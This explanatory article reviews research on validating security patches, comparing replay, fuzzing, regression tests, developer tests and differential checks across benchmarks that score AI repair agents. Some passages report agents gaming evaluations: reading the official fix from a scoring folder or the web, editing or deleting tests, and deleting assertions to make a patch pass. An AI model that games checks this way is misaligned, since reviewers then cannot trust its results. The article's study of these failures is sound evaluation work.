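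GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes three projects where critical bugs survived for years even though the projects had long been part of OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. A GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in one of them, the multimedia framework GStreamer, in December 2024. The article adds that reaching more of the code is often not enough to find bugs, and that fuzzing still needs active human oversight.

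### Flaws that do not crash

A fuzzer also needs an oracle to recognise when an input triggers the flaw. Sanitizers do this well for memory errors. *The History Is the Detector* points out that command injection, path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) and similar attacks can look like normal runs, because the program does what the attacker asked and exits without an error.

For example, the photo site has an authorisation flaw if it doesn't check who is asking for a private photo. The sanitizer detects no difference between a stranger's request and the owner's.

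Replay still works here if the tester writes an oracle for the case. For example, the test can log in as one user, request another user's private photo, and record a failure if the site sends it. Iranmanesh and colleagues used PoVs of this kind for many of their test cases, which include path traversal and code injection in Java programs. Each PoV has to use a real entry point into the program and detect the harmful effect itself.

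Searching for variants is much harder. Suppose the patch protects the full-size photo but not its thumbnail. A fuzzer may request the thumbnail and receive it, but the oracle checks only the full-size photo, so the run counts as a pass. To catch this, the oracle would need a general rule about who may see what, covering every way to access a photo. Some projects have written rules that a tester can turn into checks. In others, someone who knows what the site is supposed to do has to supply them. Without such a rule, fuzzing under a memory sanitizer gives no evidence that an authorisation flaw is gone, however many runs finish without an error report.

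### What a silent run proves

In the most favourable case, the flaw is a memory flaw, the harness reaches it and a sanitizer detects it. A fuzzer might then run the patched program 600,000 times and find nothing. Böhme argues that this result gives a limited statistical guarantee. He disputes an older view in software testing that finding nothing gives no measurable confidence, however long the fuzzer runs.

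Let *p* be the chance that one input, drawn the way this fuzzer draws them, triggers the flaw. If the runs are independent, the chance that all *n* of them are silent is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If none of 600,000 runs triggers the flaw, the upper bound on the share of inputs that trigger it is 3/600,000, or one in 200,000. If the true share were higher, that many runs would all miss it less than 5% of the time.

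If the true rate were at the bound of one in 200,000, an attacker could still succeed quickly, because fuzzers are fast. At 1,000 runs a second, 600,000 runs take ten minutes. An attacker who ran the same fuzzer for an hour would make 3.6 million attempts, and about 18 of them would succeed.

The larger problem is that the bound applies only to inputs sampled the way the fuzzer samples them. Böhme notes that his statistical claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate from its seeds, but an attacker can read the patch and choose an input to try to get around it.

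Consider one more faulty patch for the photo site. It tries to deal with negative caption lengths by dropping the minus sign, and then refuses anything over 64:

```c
n = abs(n);
if (n > 64) return ERROR;
```

This works for every length except the most negative 32-bit integer, whose positive counterpart doesn't fit in 32 bits. On ordinary machines `abs` returns that value unchanged, so it is still negative and passes the comparison, and `fread` treats it as an enormous length. A fuzzer that picks lengths at random has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of choosing this value on each run, or about 0.014% over 600,000 runs. An attacker who knows C can spot the mistake by reading two lines of code and needs only one attempt to trigger it.

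Many fuzzers deliberately try extreme numbers and would find this one quickly, but the bound would still apply only to inputs chosen the way the fuzzer chooses them, not the way an attacker would.

The calculation also assumes that runs are independent. This isn't true of *greybox* fuzzers, which use feedback from earlier inputs, because their chance of finding a flaw changes during a campaign. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* argues that for these fuzzers nobody can directly estimate the *residual risk*, the chance that the next input reveals a bug after a campaign has found none. It recommends instead estimating the chance that the next input reaches new code, which is an upper bound on the residual risk.

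Böhme borrowed a method for this from ecology. If biologists collecting insects have found many species only once, there are probably many more that they haven't found at all. Likewise, the *Good–Turing estimator* gives an estimated chance that the next input will take a new path, which is the number of paths that exactly one input has taken divided by the total number of inputs. After 12 hours on libjpeg-turbo, 447 paths had been taken only once in 63.6 million inputs, so the estimate was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was about 0.8 in a million. The fuzzer found no crash all week, but the falling estimate shows that its search was more thorough after 24 hours than after 12.

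Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found that this method can badly overestimate the risk when it counts pieces of code instead of whole paths. A single unusual input may reach a thousand new pieces of code, and the estimator counts each one separately. Their version counts the input once, and its median error was a fifth as large. This helps a tester decide when to stop fuzzing, but the estimate still applies only to the fuzzer's next input.

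### Attacking the patch with an AI agent

P2PATCH comes closer to what an attacker does, because its attacking agent can study the patched program before choosing an input. Iranmanesh and colleagues tested it on 101 known vulnerabilities, 60 in Java and 41 in C or C++. The agents received a description of the flaw and its location, but not its CVE number, the official fix or any published attack, and they had no web access. Their training data may still have included information about some of the flaws.

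In each run, the attacking agent first had to produce a working PoV, which the patching agent had to block. The attacking agent then looked for a different way to exploit the same flaw in the patched program. If it succeeded, the patch had to block the new PoV as well as the earlier ones, and the cycle began again, for up to four rounds. Both agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

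In 41 of the 101 runs (41%), the attacking agent got past a patch that had already passed its replay. It found 68 bypasses in all. Repairing one bypass did not obviously make the next harder to find, because the agent found another in 37% of the 41 runs that went on to a second round. In four runs, it was still finding new bypasses when it reached the limit.

The researchers call 41% an upper bound on distinct bypasses. The system confirmed that each new attack worked and didn't simply repeat an old one, but it didn't check whether the attack was different in kind or just another form of the same attack. This matters little for the narrower question of whether replay is enough, since a patch that stops only one form of an attack is incomplete. The 41 patches had passed only the replay at that stage. The project's tests and human review came later and might have stopped some of them.

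The result also held for three models from other companies, with a bypass found in 31% to 47% of runs. GLM 5.2 had the highest rate, though it also wrote the most complete final patches. In each run, the same model wrote the patch and attacked it, so a better patch writer also faced a better attacker.

To test the final patches, the researchers wrote 324 attacks that neither agent saw. Each works on the vulnerable version and fails on the officially fixed one. They compared P2PATCH with a single-pass repair, in which the same model wrote one patch from the same description without a PoV or an attacker.

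| | Single-pass repair | P2PATCH |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks stopped, average per vulnerability | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| Vulnerabilities with every held-out attack stopped | 65 of 101 | 76 of 101 |
| Average cost per vulnerability | $0.45 | $2.09 |

Most of the measurable gain came from attacking the patch. Giving the patch writer a PoV and requiring it to block that one attack raised the average score from 78.1% to 80.9%, a difference that could be chance. The rounds of attack raised it to 84.7% and did not lower the score for any vulnerability. They added $1.64 per vulnerability, which is small compared with the cost of a missed attack, so expense is not a strong reason to skip them.

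The results are less reassuring if the pipeline is meant to certify patches. Of the 98 accepted patches P2PATCH produced, 22 left at least one held-out attack working, and four of those 22 stopped none of the held-out attacks. All 98 had withstood the attacking agent and passed the regression checks and a review by two people, although the reviewers were looking mainly for damage to the program, weakened security code and tampering with tests.

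For one flaw in the Java library Hutool, the PoV seems to have made the patch worse. The patching agent concentrated on the path the PoV used, and its patch stopped only one of the five held-out attacks, while the single-pass patch, written without a PoV, stopped four. The attacking agent then failed to find a bypass, so nothing prompted the system to try again. An AI attacker's failure to find a bypass is limited evidence too, and no formula like 3/*n* applies to it, because nobody knows how the agent's attempts relate to those of a determined human or a stronger model.

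### Official fixes with remaining gaps

Iranmanesh and colleagues also wrote 66 attacks that still worked after the official fixes, covering 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities. They confirmed each attack by running it on both the vulnerable and fixed versions.

They then traced what had happened to the gaps. Of the 23 whose history they could determine, maintainers had later closed 14, typically about two years after the original fix. One was in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. Its maintainers added a check in 2016 to keep files inside the destination folder, but the check was incomplete. Someone else independently found the gap, which received its own CVE number nine and a half years after the first fix. The other nine gaps were still in the current code of eight projects, and the researchers reported them to those projects.

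A gap in the code is not always a practical danger, because some of the attacks call a library function directly, and whether an outsider could reach that function depends on the program that uses it. The 101 vulnerabilities are not a random sample, so the result doesn't mean that 40% of all security fixes are incomplete, but it suggests that the true share is higher than the 2.6% of catalogued vulnerabilities with a known follow-up fix.

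Incomplete official fixes also make AI patches harder to score. On the 40 vulnerabilities whose official fixes left a gap, the single-pass patches stopped an average of 42.1% of the additional attacks, and P2PATCH's patches stopped 62.5%. The official fixes stopped none because the researchers had selected attacks that those fixes miss. An evaluation that treats the official fix as the correct answer gives an AI patch no credit for stopping these attacks, and may count the patch as wrong for rejecting an input that the official version accepts.

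## Running the project's tests, and the tests maintainers write for the fix

Replay and fuzzing test for the flaw. A pipeline usually runs the project's regression suite to find out whether a patch has broken something else.

A pass means that the patched program still gives the expected results in the cases those tests cover. This is useful when many other parts of the program call the function being patched. A pass is weaker evidence about the code around the flaw, because the vulnerable version passed the same tests. If one of them had sent the photo site a very long caption, the developers would probably have found the overrun before an attacker did. The suite therefore tends to have the weakest coverage where the patch changes the code.

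Passing the project's tests is also almost no evidence that the flaw is gone. Le and colleagues, who study how benchmarks score security patches, had an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.0 try to fix 112 real bugs. The known attack still worked afterwards in 25 cases, but the project's own tests failed in only three, so in at least 22 cases the tests passed on a program that was still vulnerable.

The suite can also reject a good patch. If an old test uploads a 70-byte caption and expects all 70 bytes back, every correct patch will fail it. And an agent that can edit the project's files can change or delete the tests, deliberately or not. Le and colleagues found four benchmarks where this could happen, because the existing suite runs on the agent's own copy of the project.

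### The PHP range() bug

PHP is a programming language for websites, and its `range()` function makes lists. `range(1, 5)` gives the numbers from 1 to 5, and `range('a', 'e')` gives the letters from a to e. Callers may also mix a number and a quoted character, as in `range(9.9, '0')`. According to a design document on PHP's wiki, the function reads both arguments as numbers if one is a quoted digit, so this call should count down from 9.9 in steps of one.

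Instead it crashed. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, trace the crash to a shortcut in the code. The function gives each argument a type code, such as 5 for a number with a decimal point, 6 for a string and 7 for an array. It then adds the two codes, here called `a` and `b`:

```c
if (a >= 6 || b >= 6) {     /* at least one looks like a string */
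    if (a + b < 12)         /* meant to ask: is either one a number? */
        use_numbers();
    else
        use_characters();
}
```

Two ordinary strings add up to 12, so the function makes a list of characters, as it should. A decimal number and an ordinary string add up to 11, so it makes a list of numbers. But `'0'` could be either a character or a number, and `range()` marks a one-digit string like this by borrowing code 7. The sum for `range(9.9, '0')` is then 5 + 7 = 12. The function goes on to treat 9.9 as a string, uses its bits as a memory address and crashes. A whole number has code 4, so `range(9, '0')` adds up to 11 and works, which may be why the bug went unnoticed. (Both papers explain the 7 as a real array supplied by the caller, but the bug report and the maintainers' test both name `range(9.9, '0')` as the call that crashed.)

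PHP's maintainers replaced the sum with the condition it was meant to test, `a < 6 || b < 6`. An AI repair tool kept the sum and, just before the function reads the characters, added a check that stops with an error if either argument isn't a string.

| Check | Maintainers' patch | AI tool's patch |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the attack | No crash | No crash |
| PHP's existing tests, about 18,700 of them | Pass | Pass |
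| Developer's test: `range(9.9, '0')` | Returns ten numbers, from 9.9 down to 0.9 | Stops with an error |

The check in the AI tool's patch affects only calls that the old code would have misread, so a test that passed before the patch could hardly fail because of it. More tests of behaviour that already worked would not have helped. A replay only looks for a crash, while the developer's test makes the call that used to crash and also lists the ten numbers it should return.

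### How maintainers write these tests

The PHP bug is one of 209 vulnerabilities in PVBench, a benchmark that Yu and colleagues built from 20 open-source C and C++ projects. Each vulnerability comes with at least one PoV, the project's regression suite and the developer's tests.

In PHP and ten other projects, the developer's tests compare the program's output with the expected output. In four libraries, they check the result of each function call. The other five projects are mostly interpreters for programming languages, and their tests are scripts that check their own results. For example, Python once crashed on the call `sys.remote_exec(0, None)`. The developer's test requires Python to report a type error for that call and for a similar one that passes 123 instead of `None`.

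For tests that compare output, maintainers can run the fixed program on the PoV and record what it prints. Five of the projects, including PHP and the compiler toolkit LLVM, have scripts that help with this. This method is quick, but it ties the test to a particular fix, sometimes down to the wording of an error message.

### Patches that pass the usual checks and fail the developer's test

Yu and colleagues tested three AI repair tools on PVBench using two language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from the first half of 2025. Each tool made five attempts per vulnerability with each model, for 6,270 attempts in all. Of these, 2,952 produced a patch that stopped the attack and passed the project's existing tests. But 1,250 of those patches (42.3%) failed the tests that developers wrote for the fix. The failure rate ranged from 32% to 50% depending on the tool and model.

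The failures were spread unevenly across the vulnerabilities. For 59 of the 209, the tools produced patches that passed the usual checks, but all of those patches failed the developer's tests. Choosing among the candidates, for instance by taking the most common one, could not have yielded a good patch for these vulnerabilities.

The researchers compared each rejected patch with the maintainers' fix and assigned it a cause:

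| Cause | Patches | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification violation | 680 | 54% | The PHP patch that refuses `range(9.9, '0')` |
| Incorrect root cause | 515 | 41% | A patch to Python that guards a general-purpose function against a missing value, when the mistake was in letting a script create an object without a required field |
| Poor code practice | 55 | 4% | A patch to LLVM with an overflow check that the compiler may remove |

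The first group is the largest. Its patches change the right part of the program, but the models didn't know, or didn't respect, what the code was supposed to do. Yu and colleagues point out that this information is often in manuals and specifications, not in the code.

The label "poor code practice" understates the problem with the LLVM patch. The patch added two signed numbers and then checked for overflow by testing whether the total was too small. C++ doesn't define what happens when a signed number overflows, so a compiler may assume that it never does and delete the check, leaving the running program without a safeguard that appears in the source code.

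Patches for null pointer bugs and stack buffer overflows failed especially often. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because both have a standard repair, a null check or a bounds check, which a model can easily add without looking for the cause.

### Three generations of Claude

Le and colleagues tested newer models on 112 bugs from 84 projects. Of these bugs, 62 are in Go, 25 in Rust, and 25 in C or C++. Every patch goes through four of the usual checks in order: a build, ten replays of the PoV, the regression suite, and the suite again with the developer's test added.

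The researchers kept only bugs for which the official fix passes all four. They then ran the same agent, the open-source program OpenCode, with each of three Claude models.

| Model | Passed replay | Passed regression suite | Passed developer's tests | Share of patches passing replay that failed the developer's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
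| Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

Of the 101 Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the attack, 33 failed the developer's tests. The regression suite did not help tell the models apart, and the weakest model scored highest on it.

The paper says that scores on the developer's tests rose much more slowly than replay scores, but across its three models the developer's-test score rose more, by 16.9 percentage points compared with 12.5 for replay. The models are getting better at writing the patch that maintainers wanted, as well as at stopping the crash. Still, if a pipeline had merged every patch that passed replay, one in three of the merged patches would have failed the maintainers' own tests.

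The gap is also large for stronger agents. The three best on *PatchBench* pass nearly every replay of the attack but solve only about half of the tasks when the benchmark also tests attack variants and the program's behaviour on valid inputs.

### What the agent was told

These scores depend on how the researchers set up the test. In one experiment, Le and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.0 with and without the scripts for building and testing each project. With the scripts, its replay score on the C and C++ bugs rose from 18 bugs (72%) to 23 (92%), but its score on the developer's tests rose only from seven bugs to nine. Build steps vary from one C or C++ project to the next, and an agent can't check its work without building the program. The scripts made little difference in Go and Rust, where most projects build with standard commands.

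Showing the agent the PoV had a similar effect. The Go PoVs are short, readable programs, and seeing them raised the number of Go patches that passed replay from 43 to 59 out of 62, but the number that passed the developer's tests rose only from 26 to 30. Most of the improvement was on the check the agent had seen, as the earlier work on overfitting would predict. The C and C++ PoVs are mostly files that a model can't easily interpret, and showing the agent where to find them changed neither score.

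A developer's test is a held-out check only if the official fix is out of reach as well. In separate runs with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, Le and colleagues saw the answer leak in three ways:

- With web search turned on, the agent downloaded the official fix in its first few steps.
- With the project's full change history available, it found an earlier fix for a related bug that contained the same change, and copied it almost line for line.
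- With access to a folder meant for the scoring program, it found the official patch and reproduced it exactly.

The researchers don't regard the search through the history as cheating, since a human developer would do the same. But a high score from such a run doesn't measure how well the agent would do on a new flaw, which has no existing fix to find. Some of the official fixes may also have been in the models' training data.

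The setup can also fail a correct patch. In Fiber, a web framework written in Go, the agent fixed the root cause and extended an existing test to cover the fix, as good practice recommends. The maintainers had rewritten the same test. The scoring program could not insert their version because the agent had changed the lines to be replaced, so it recorded a failure without running the test. Such collisions affected up to about 32% of cases in a full run. The researchers now restore the original test files before adding the maintainers' changes.

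### Valid fixes that fail the test

A developer's test may also reject a correct patch because it differs from the developer's own fix. Suppose the photo site's maintainers decide to cut long captions to 64 bytes, and their test expects the shortened caption. A patch that refuses long captions would fail the test, although it is just as secure. If many of the 1,250 rejected patches in PVBench were like this, the 42.3% figure would be much too high.

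Yu and colleagues checked how reliable the developers' tests were by reading the 1,702 patches that passed. They judged 1,266 of them (74%) equivalent to the maintainers' fix. Another 264 worked but were slower or harder to justify. The remaining 172 (10%) passed even though they got around a safety check instead of fixing the flaw, for example by deleting an assertion (a line that stops the program if something is wrong) or by setting aside far more memory than the program needed.

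However, this analysis covers only the patches that passed, and the objection is about those that failed. When the researchers sorted the failures, they had no category for valid fixes that differed from the maintainers'. They labelled a patch "incorrect root cause" if it changed a different function from the maintainers' patch, so a sound repair elsewhere in the program would get that label too. PVBench therefore doesn't measure how often the tests reject valid patches.

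PatchEval, a benchmark from ByteDance and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, gives better evidence that the objection has some force. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested patches for 230 vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python, and the best system repaired 53 (23.0%). In July 2026 the project released PatchEval-Verified, which covers 230 vulnerabilities with rewritten tests. According to the release notes, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs / Agents on Patching Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026), some of the old tests came from the projects' own suites and were too closely tied to one way of making the repair. The new tests are meant to check whether the attack still works, regardless of how the patch tries to stop it.

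OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol has the best score on the new version, 193 of 230 (83.9%). Much of that rise must come from better models, but the effect of rewriting the tests is unknown because the release notes don't give scores for the same patches under both sets. According to the notes, some official fixes may fail the new tests. A test modelled on the official fix can thus reject a different repair that works, or accept an official one that leaves a gap.

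Two studies of ordinary bug fixing measured false rejection, and their results seem to conflict. Both use SWE-bench Verified, whose tests also come from the maintainers' fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed. In 35.5% of them, the tests required details that a correct patch need not have. One test, for example, required a specific function name that was not in the bug report. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 bugs, and found valid patches for only one bug.

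The difference probably comes from how each study chose its cases. OpenAI looked only at tasks that a strong model kept failing, which are bound to include a disproportionate share of unfair tests. METR's sample is small, but it wasn't limited to such tasks. If this is right, false rejections matter more as models improve, because a stronger model fails fewer fair tests but just as many unfair ones. Some of the 33 patches from Opus 4.7 that stopped the attack but failed the developer's tests may well be acceptable. It is much harder to believe that most of PVBench's 1,250 are acceptable, since they came from weaker models and include many patches like the one for `range()`.

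### Tests that arrive with the fix

A team repairing a new flaw rarely has a developer's test for it, because maintainers usually write that test along with their own fix. Tests made by recording the fixed program's output can't be created until the fix exists. For this reason, Yu and colleagues describe their method as suited to evaluating repair tools rather than running inside one, and they leave generating such tests from scratch to future work.

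An AI system could write its own test in the same way, by recording what its patched program does, but its patch would then pass automatically. For example, the AI tool's test would expect an error for `range(9.9, '0')`.

Sometimes the test already exists, as when maintainers have fixed the current version of a program and need the same repair in older releases. Someone could also have written the test for `range()` before any fix, because PHP's documentation explains how the function treats a digit in quotation marks. Writing a test before the fix is possible only when the project has documented what should happen in the case that causes the crash.

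## Comparing the patched program's behaviour with a reference

A test needs an expected result, which somebody usually has to write. Differential testing takes the expected result from another version of the program instead, so a fuzzer can supply thousands of inputs without anyone working out the right answer for each. Researchers use the method to score patches, and Google's patching agent, CodeMender, also uses it.

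A tester could upload 1,000 photos with captions of various lengths to the old and patched versions of the photo site and compare the pages they return. The patch that refuses every caption would fail on the first short caption, although it passed the replay and the regression suite.

The method has four steps:

1. Choose the two versions. One is the patched program, and the other is the reference.
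2. Generate harmless inputs, which are inputs that don't trigger the flaw. The most useful ones follow the attack's path most of the way, because they run the code that the patch changed.
3. Decide what to compare. This can be the program's final output, the files it writes, or internal values such as variables.
4. Discard unstable outputs. A page that prints the current time differs between any two runs, so the tester runs one version several times and ignores whatever varies.

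### Two possible references

The vulnerable version is always available, and it handles most harmless inputs correctly. In the OpenSC example, the vulnerable version creates a file for every valid name, while the faulty patch creates none, so comparing them on any valid name exposes the mistake.

However, a correct patch may change the program's behaviour on harmless inputs. Sarker and Lahiri give another OpenSC case, in which the maintainers corrected an off-by-one comparison and added a second limit to the same loop. The fixed program therefore behaves differently on some inputs that never crashed the old one. In mruby, the old compiler could produce wrong results without crashing, so a bad patch that preserved those results would match the vulnerable version, while a good patch would not.

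A reference patch is a better standard because it already includes the intended changes, but someone must have written it first. It is also only one way to fix the flaw. Wu and colleagues point out that two correct patches may return different permissible outputs, or may differ in how they handle an input that the requirements don't cover.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* measured how often a difference in behaviour is an error, using patches for ordinary bugs. A language model wrote tests designed to pass on the AI's patch and fail on the maintainers' patch, or the reverse. These tests exposed different behaviour in 29.6% of the plausible patches. The researchers examined 77 of these and found 22 (28.6%) certainly incorrect. Some of the other 55 may also be wrong, because the study had a label for uncertain cases. The most common source of differences (46.8%)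 was that both patches made a similar change in slightly different ways.

One of the clear errors was in SymPy, a Python library for mathematics. With automatic evaluation turned off, SymPy rejected points with whole-number coordinates and wrongly reported that the coordinates were imaginary. The maintainers corrected the check for imaginary numbers, while the AI's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. A generated test then tried to create a point with an imaginary coordinate, and only the maintainers' version rejected it.

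A person can quickly settle a case like this once the test has flagged it. A pipeline without reviewers has to either treat every difference as a failure or let some through. If most differences are harmless, treating them all as failures discards many good patches.

### AutoPatchBench and internal values

Meta (2025) built AutoPatchBench, an early benchmark for AI security patches, around a comparison with the official fix. The benchmark contains 136 crashes that fuzzing found in C and C++ projects. A patch first has to build and stop the crash. The patched program then goes through ten minutes of fuzzing and a comparison of its internal state with that of the officially fixed program.

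Since an AI may repair a different function from the one the maintainers changed, the two programs must be compared at a point they have in common. The benchmark records the chain of function calls leading to each repair and finds the nearest function that the chains share. In the function above that one, a debugger reads the arguments, return values and local variables of both programs. The benchmark runs each input three times to identify values that change from run to run. It also ignores any field with "build" or "time" in its name.

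Meta tried several models on 113 of the simpler crashes, where the root cause lies within a single function. The models produced patches that built and stopped the crash in about 60% of cases, but only 5% to 11% of cases had patches that also passed the fuzzing and the comparison. With Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figure fell from 61.1% to 5.3%. Those models are now old, and Meta's basic patch generator could edit only one function from the crash stack, so the scores are weak evidence of how current agents would perform.

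Meta's test of the comparison itself is still useful. Security experts read 44 patches written by Llama 4 Maverick that had passed the fuzzing, and judged each against the official fix:

| | Experts accepted the patch | Experts rejected the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison passed | 5 | 7 |
| Comparison failed | 0 | 32 |

The comparison caught 32 of the 39 bad patches, which greatly reduces how much reviewers have to read. But seven of the 12 patches that passed were wrong, so a pass alone would not have justified merging a patch. The comparison rejected none of the good patches, which is encouraging, but there were only five. A check that wrongly rejects 45% of good patches would still pass all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

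*PatchBench* criticises this kind of comparison because two programs can behave identically while their intermediate values differ. Comparing those values can therefore reject a good patch. For example, two correct patches for the photo site might keep the caption length in different variables but show users the same captions.

Some of Meta's comparisons were also inconclusive. If both programs timed out, the benchmark counted their behaviour as the same. In other cases, the original attack never reached the comparison point in the officially fixed program, so there was no state to compare.

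### Remembered fixes

PatchBench, published in September 2026, compares final outputs instead. Its 213 tasks come from 32 C and C++ projects, and it is also designed to prevent agents from succeeding by remembering an old fix from their training data.

To find out how much this matters, the researchers measured how closely AI patches resembled the official ones on the 300 tasks of an older benchmark. Their score, DiffBLEU, is a weighted sum:

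DiffBLEU = 0.3 × *text* + 0.3 × *keywords* + 0.2 × *structure* + 0.2 × *data flow*

The first two terms measure the overlap between the changed lines, and the second gives more weight to programming keywords. The other two compare the structure of the surrounding code and how data moves through it. The researchers treated any patch scoring above 0.75 as probably memorised.

| Model | Above 0.75 when given only the vulnerable code | Above 0.75 when working as an agent |
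|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% |

The researchers suspect that access to the whole project helps a model recall the fix. But the model may instead be working out the repair, since an agent that can run the program is more likely to find the right one, and many security fixes are short checks with only a few sensible forms. The researchers tuned the 0.75 threshold to agree with people's judgements of whether two patches were similar, so meeting it doesn't prove that a model remembered the fix. Some of the patches counted in the 25% average may therefore have been worked out rather than recalled.

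### How PatchBench makes its tasks

The researchers started with historical vulnerabilities and changed them in four steps:

1. They kept flaws whose official fix lies outside the crash stack, so that an agent can't find the right place simply by reading the crash report.
2. They reversed each official fix, which gave them a change that reintroduces the flaw, and applied it to the newest version of the project where the attack worked again.
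3. They rewrote the code around the flaw without changing what it does, for example by renaming variables, restructuring loops or moving a condition into a new function. The official patch no longer fits this code.
4. They audited each official fix by hand. If it missed the root cause, they dropped the task, and if it contained unrelated changes, they removed them. The result became the reference patch.

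The audit was necessary because some recorded fixes don't repair the flaw. For example, the source dataset lists a change to Skia, a graphics library, as the repair of a buffer overflow. The change actually altered the fuzzer's input format, so the saved attack no longer caused a crash, but the flaw remained.

On the finished tasks, the share of patches above the 0.75 threshold fell to between 0% and 1.4% for the three agents measured. About 40% of patches scored zero, meaning they edited entirely different places from the reference patch. Since PatchBench selects flaws that are hard to locate, some of this drop would have happened even without memorisation. Still, the agents clearly didn't earn their scores on the new tasks by copying.

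### The inputs and the checks

For each task, the researchers fuzzed the vulnerable program in the two ways described earlier. They then ran every input on both the vulnerable program and the one with the reference patch. Inputs that crashed only the vulnerable program became the *crashing inputs*, and inputs that crashed neither became the *harmless inputs*.

The *security check* requires that no crashing input trigger a sanitizer error in the patched program. The *semantic check* has three parts, and a patch must pass all of them:

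- No harmless input triggers a sanitizer error, which would suggest that the patch has added a new flaw.
- On every harmless input, the final output matches that of the program with the reference patch. Depending on the program, the output may be a decoded value, a parsed object or a file.
- The patched program passes every project test that the program with the reference patch passes.

Comparing outputs is complicated because many programs immediately reject a fuzzer's random bytes. If two versions both return "invalid file", their outputs match even though neither has processed the input. When fuzzing produced no input with a comparable output, the researchers wrapped the inputs in the smallest structure that the program would accept. They required at least one comparable harmless input per task. This minimum is low, and a task with few such inputs provides few chances to expose a bad patch.

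Comparing behaviour only on harmless inputs also avoids one kind of false rejection. A 70-byte caption overruns the photo site's buffer, so it doesn't count as harmless, and a patch can either refuse it or shorten it without failing the comparison.

But the same rule would also exclude PHP's `range(9.9, '0')` from PatchBench's output comparison, because that call used to crash. PatchBench would therefore accept the AI patch that stops with an error where PHP should return ten numbers, unless that patch also changed something else or failed one of the project's tests.

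### What passed

The researchers ran 11 agents, including Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck, the top three systems in the AI Cyber Challenge. Each agent received the PoC, the sanitizer's report and working build commands, but had no web access. The table lists the three best agents and the three contest systems. The last column is the fourth column divided by the first.

| Agent | Passed replay | Passed security check | Passed semantic check | Passed both checks | Share of patches passing replay that passed both |
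|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% | 61% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% | 59% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% | 58% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% | 53% |
| Buttercup | 72.3% | 58.2% | 64.8% | 42.7% | 59% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% | 64% |

Codex stopped the original attack in 207 of the 213 tasks (97.2%). Of those 207 patches, 126 (about 61%, or 59.2% of all tasks) passed every check. Of the other 81 patches, 33 still crashed on a variant of the attack. The remaining 48 stopped every variant but failed the semantic check, so a pipeline that only replayed and fuzzed attacks would have accepted them.

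Across all 11 agents, an average of 83.1% of patches passed the replay and 45.3% passed both checks, so replay alone overstated success by a factor of 1.83. It also ranked the agents misleadingly. OpenHands with GPT-5 came fourth on replay, at 96.2%, but eighth once the other checks were counted. Sixty-seven of the tasks were not solved by any agent. Raising Codex's spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased its score only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

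The contest systems did worse than general-purpose coding agents, even though they ran on the same recent models and Atlantis had up to $20 per task. PatchBench attributes much of this to designs that suited older, weaker models. For instance, one component of Atlantis can edit only a single function per patch, and Buttercup often produced no patch because it failed to find the relevant code. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), by Team Atlanta, the group that built Atlantis, reports rapid progress by general-purpose agents. The best correctly patched about 45 of the contest's 63 final vulnerabilities, up from 33 for Claude Code with an older model in 2025.

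For a pipeline that merges patches unread, though, the last column of the table matters more than the number of tasks solved, since a wrong patch is worse than none. RoboDuck solved the fewest tasks, but its patches that stopped the attack were about as likely as Codex's to pass everything. Its design lets the model end a run when it isn't confident, so it probably skipped some of the harder tasks.

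### Why the patches failed

The researchers examined patches that stopped the original attack but failed a later check, and found four recurring patterns.

The most common type of failure was a local guard near the crash, which accounted for 41 of Codex's 81 failures. In RDKit, a chemistry library, Codex enlarged an array just before the point where the program overran it, but with other inputs the same bad values could still reach other arrays. Researchers had described this kind of incomplete fix years earlier in ordinary bug repair.

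In the second pattern, the agent stopped the crash by changing the wrong part of the program, which then produced wrong results. Assimp, a library that reads 3D models, had a loop that skipped a face of the model without advancing its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented the overflow but changed the number of faces in the result. Comparing outputs can reveal this kind of error, which a sanitizer can't detect.

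Some agents deleted the code that crashed. That can be correct when a program frees the same memory twice and the patch removes the second free. But in nDPI, a tool for analysing network traffic, Buttercup wrongly removed the whole block that extracts information about encrypted connections. The fourth and less frequent pattern was adding a check so broad that it also rejected valid inputs.

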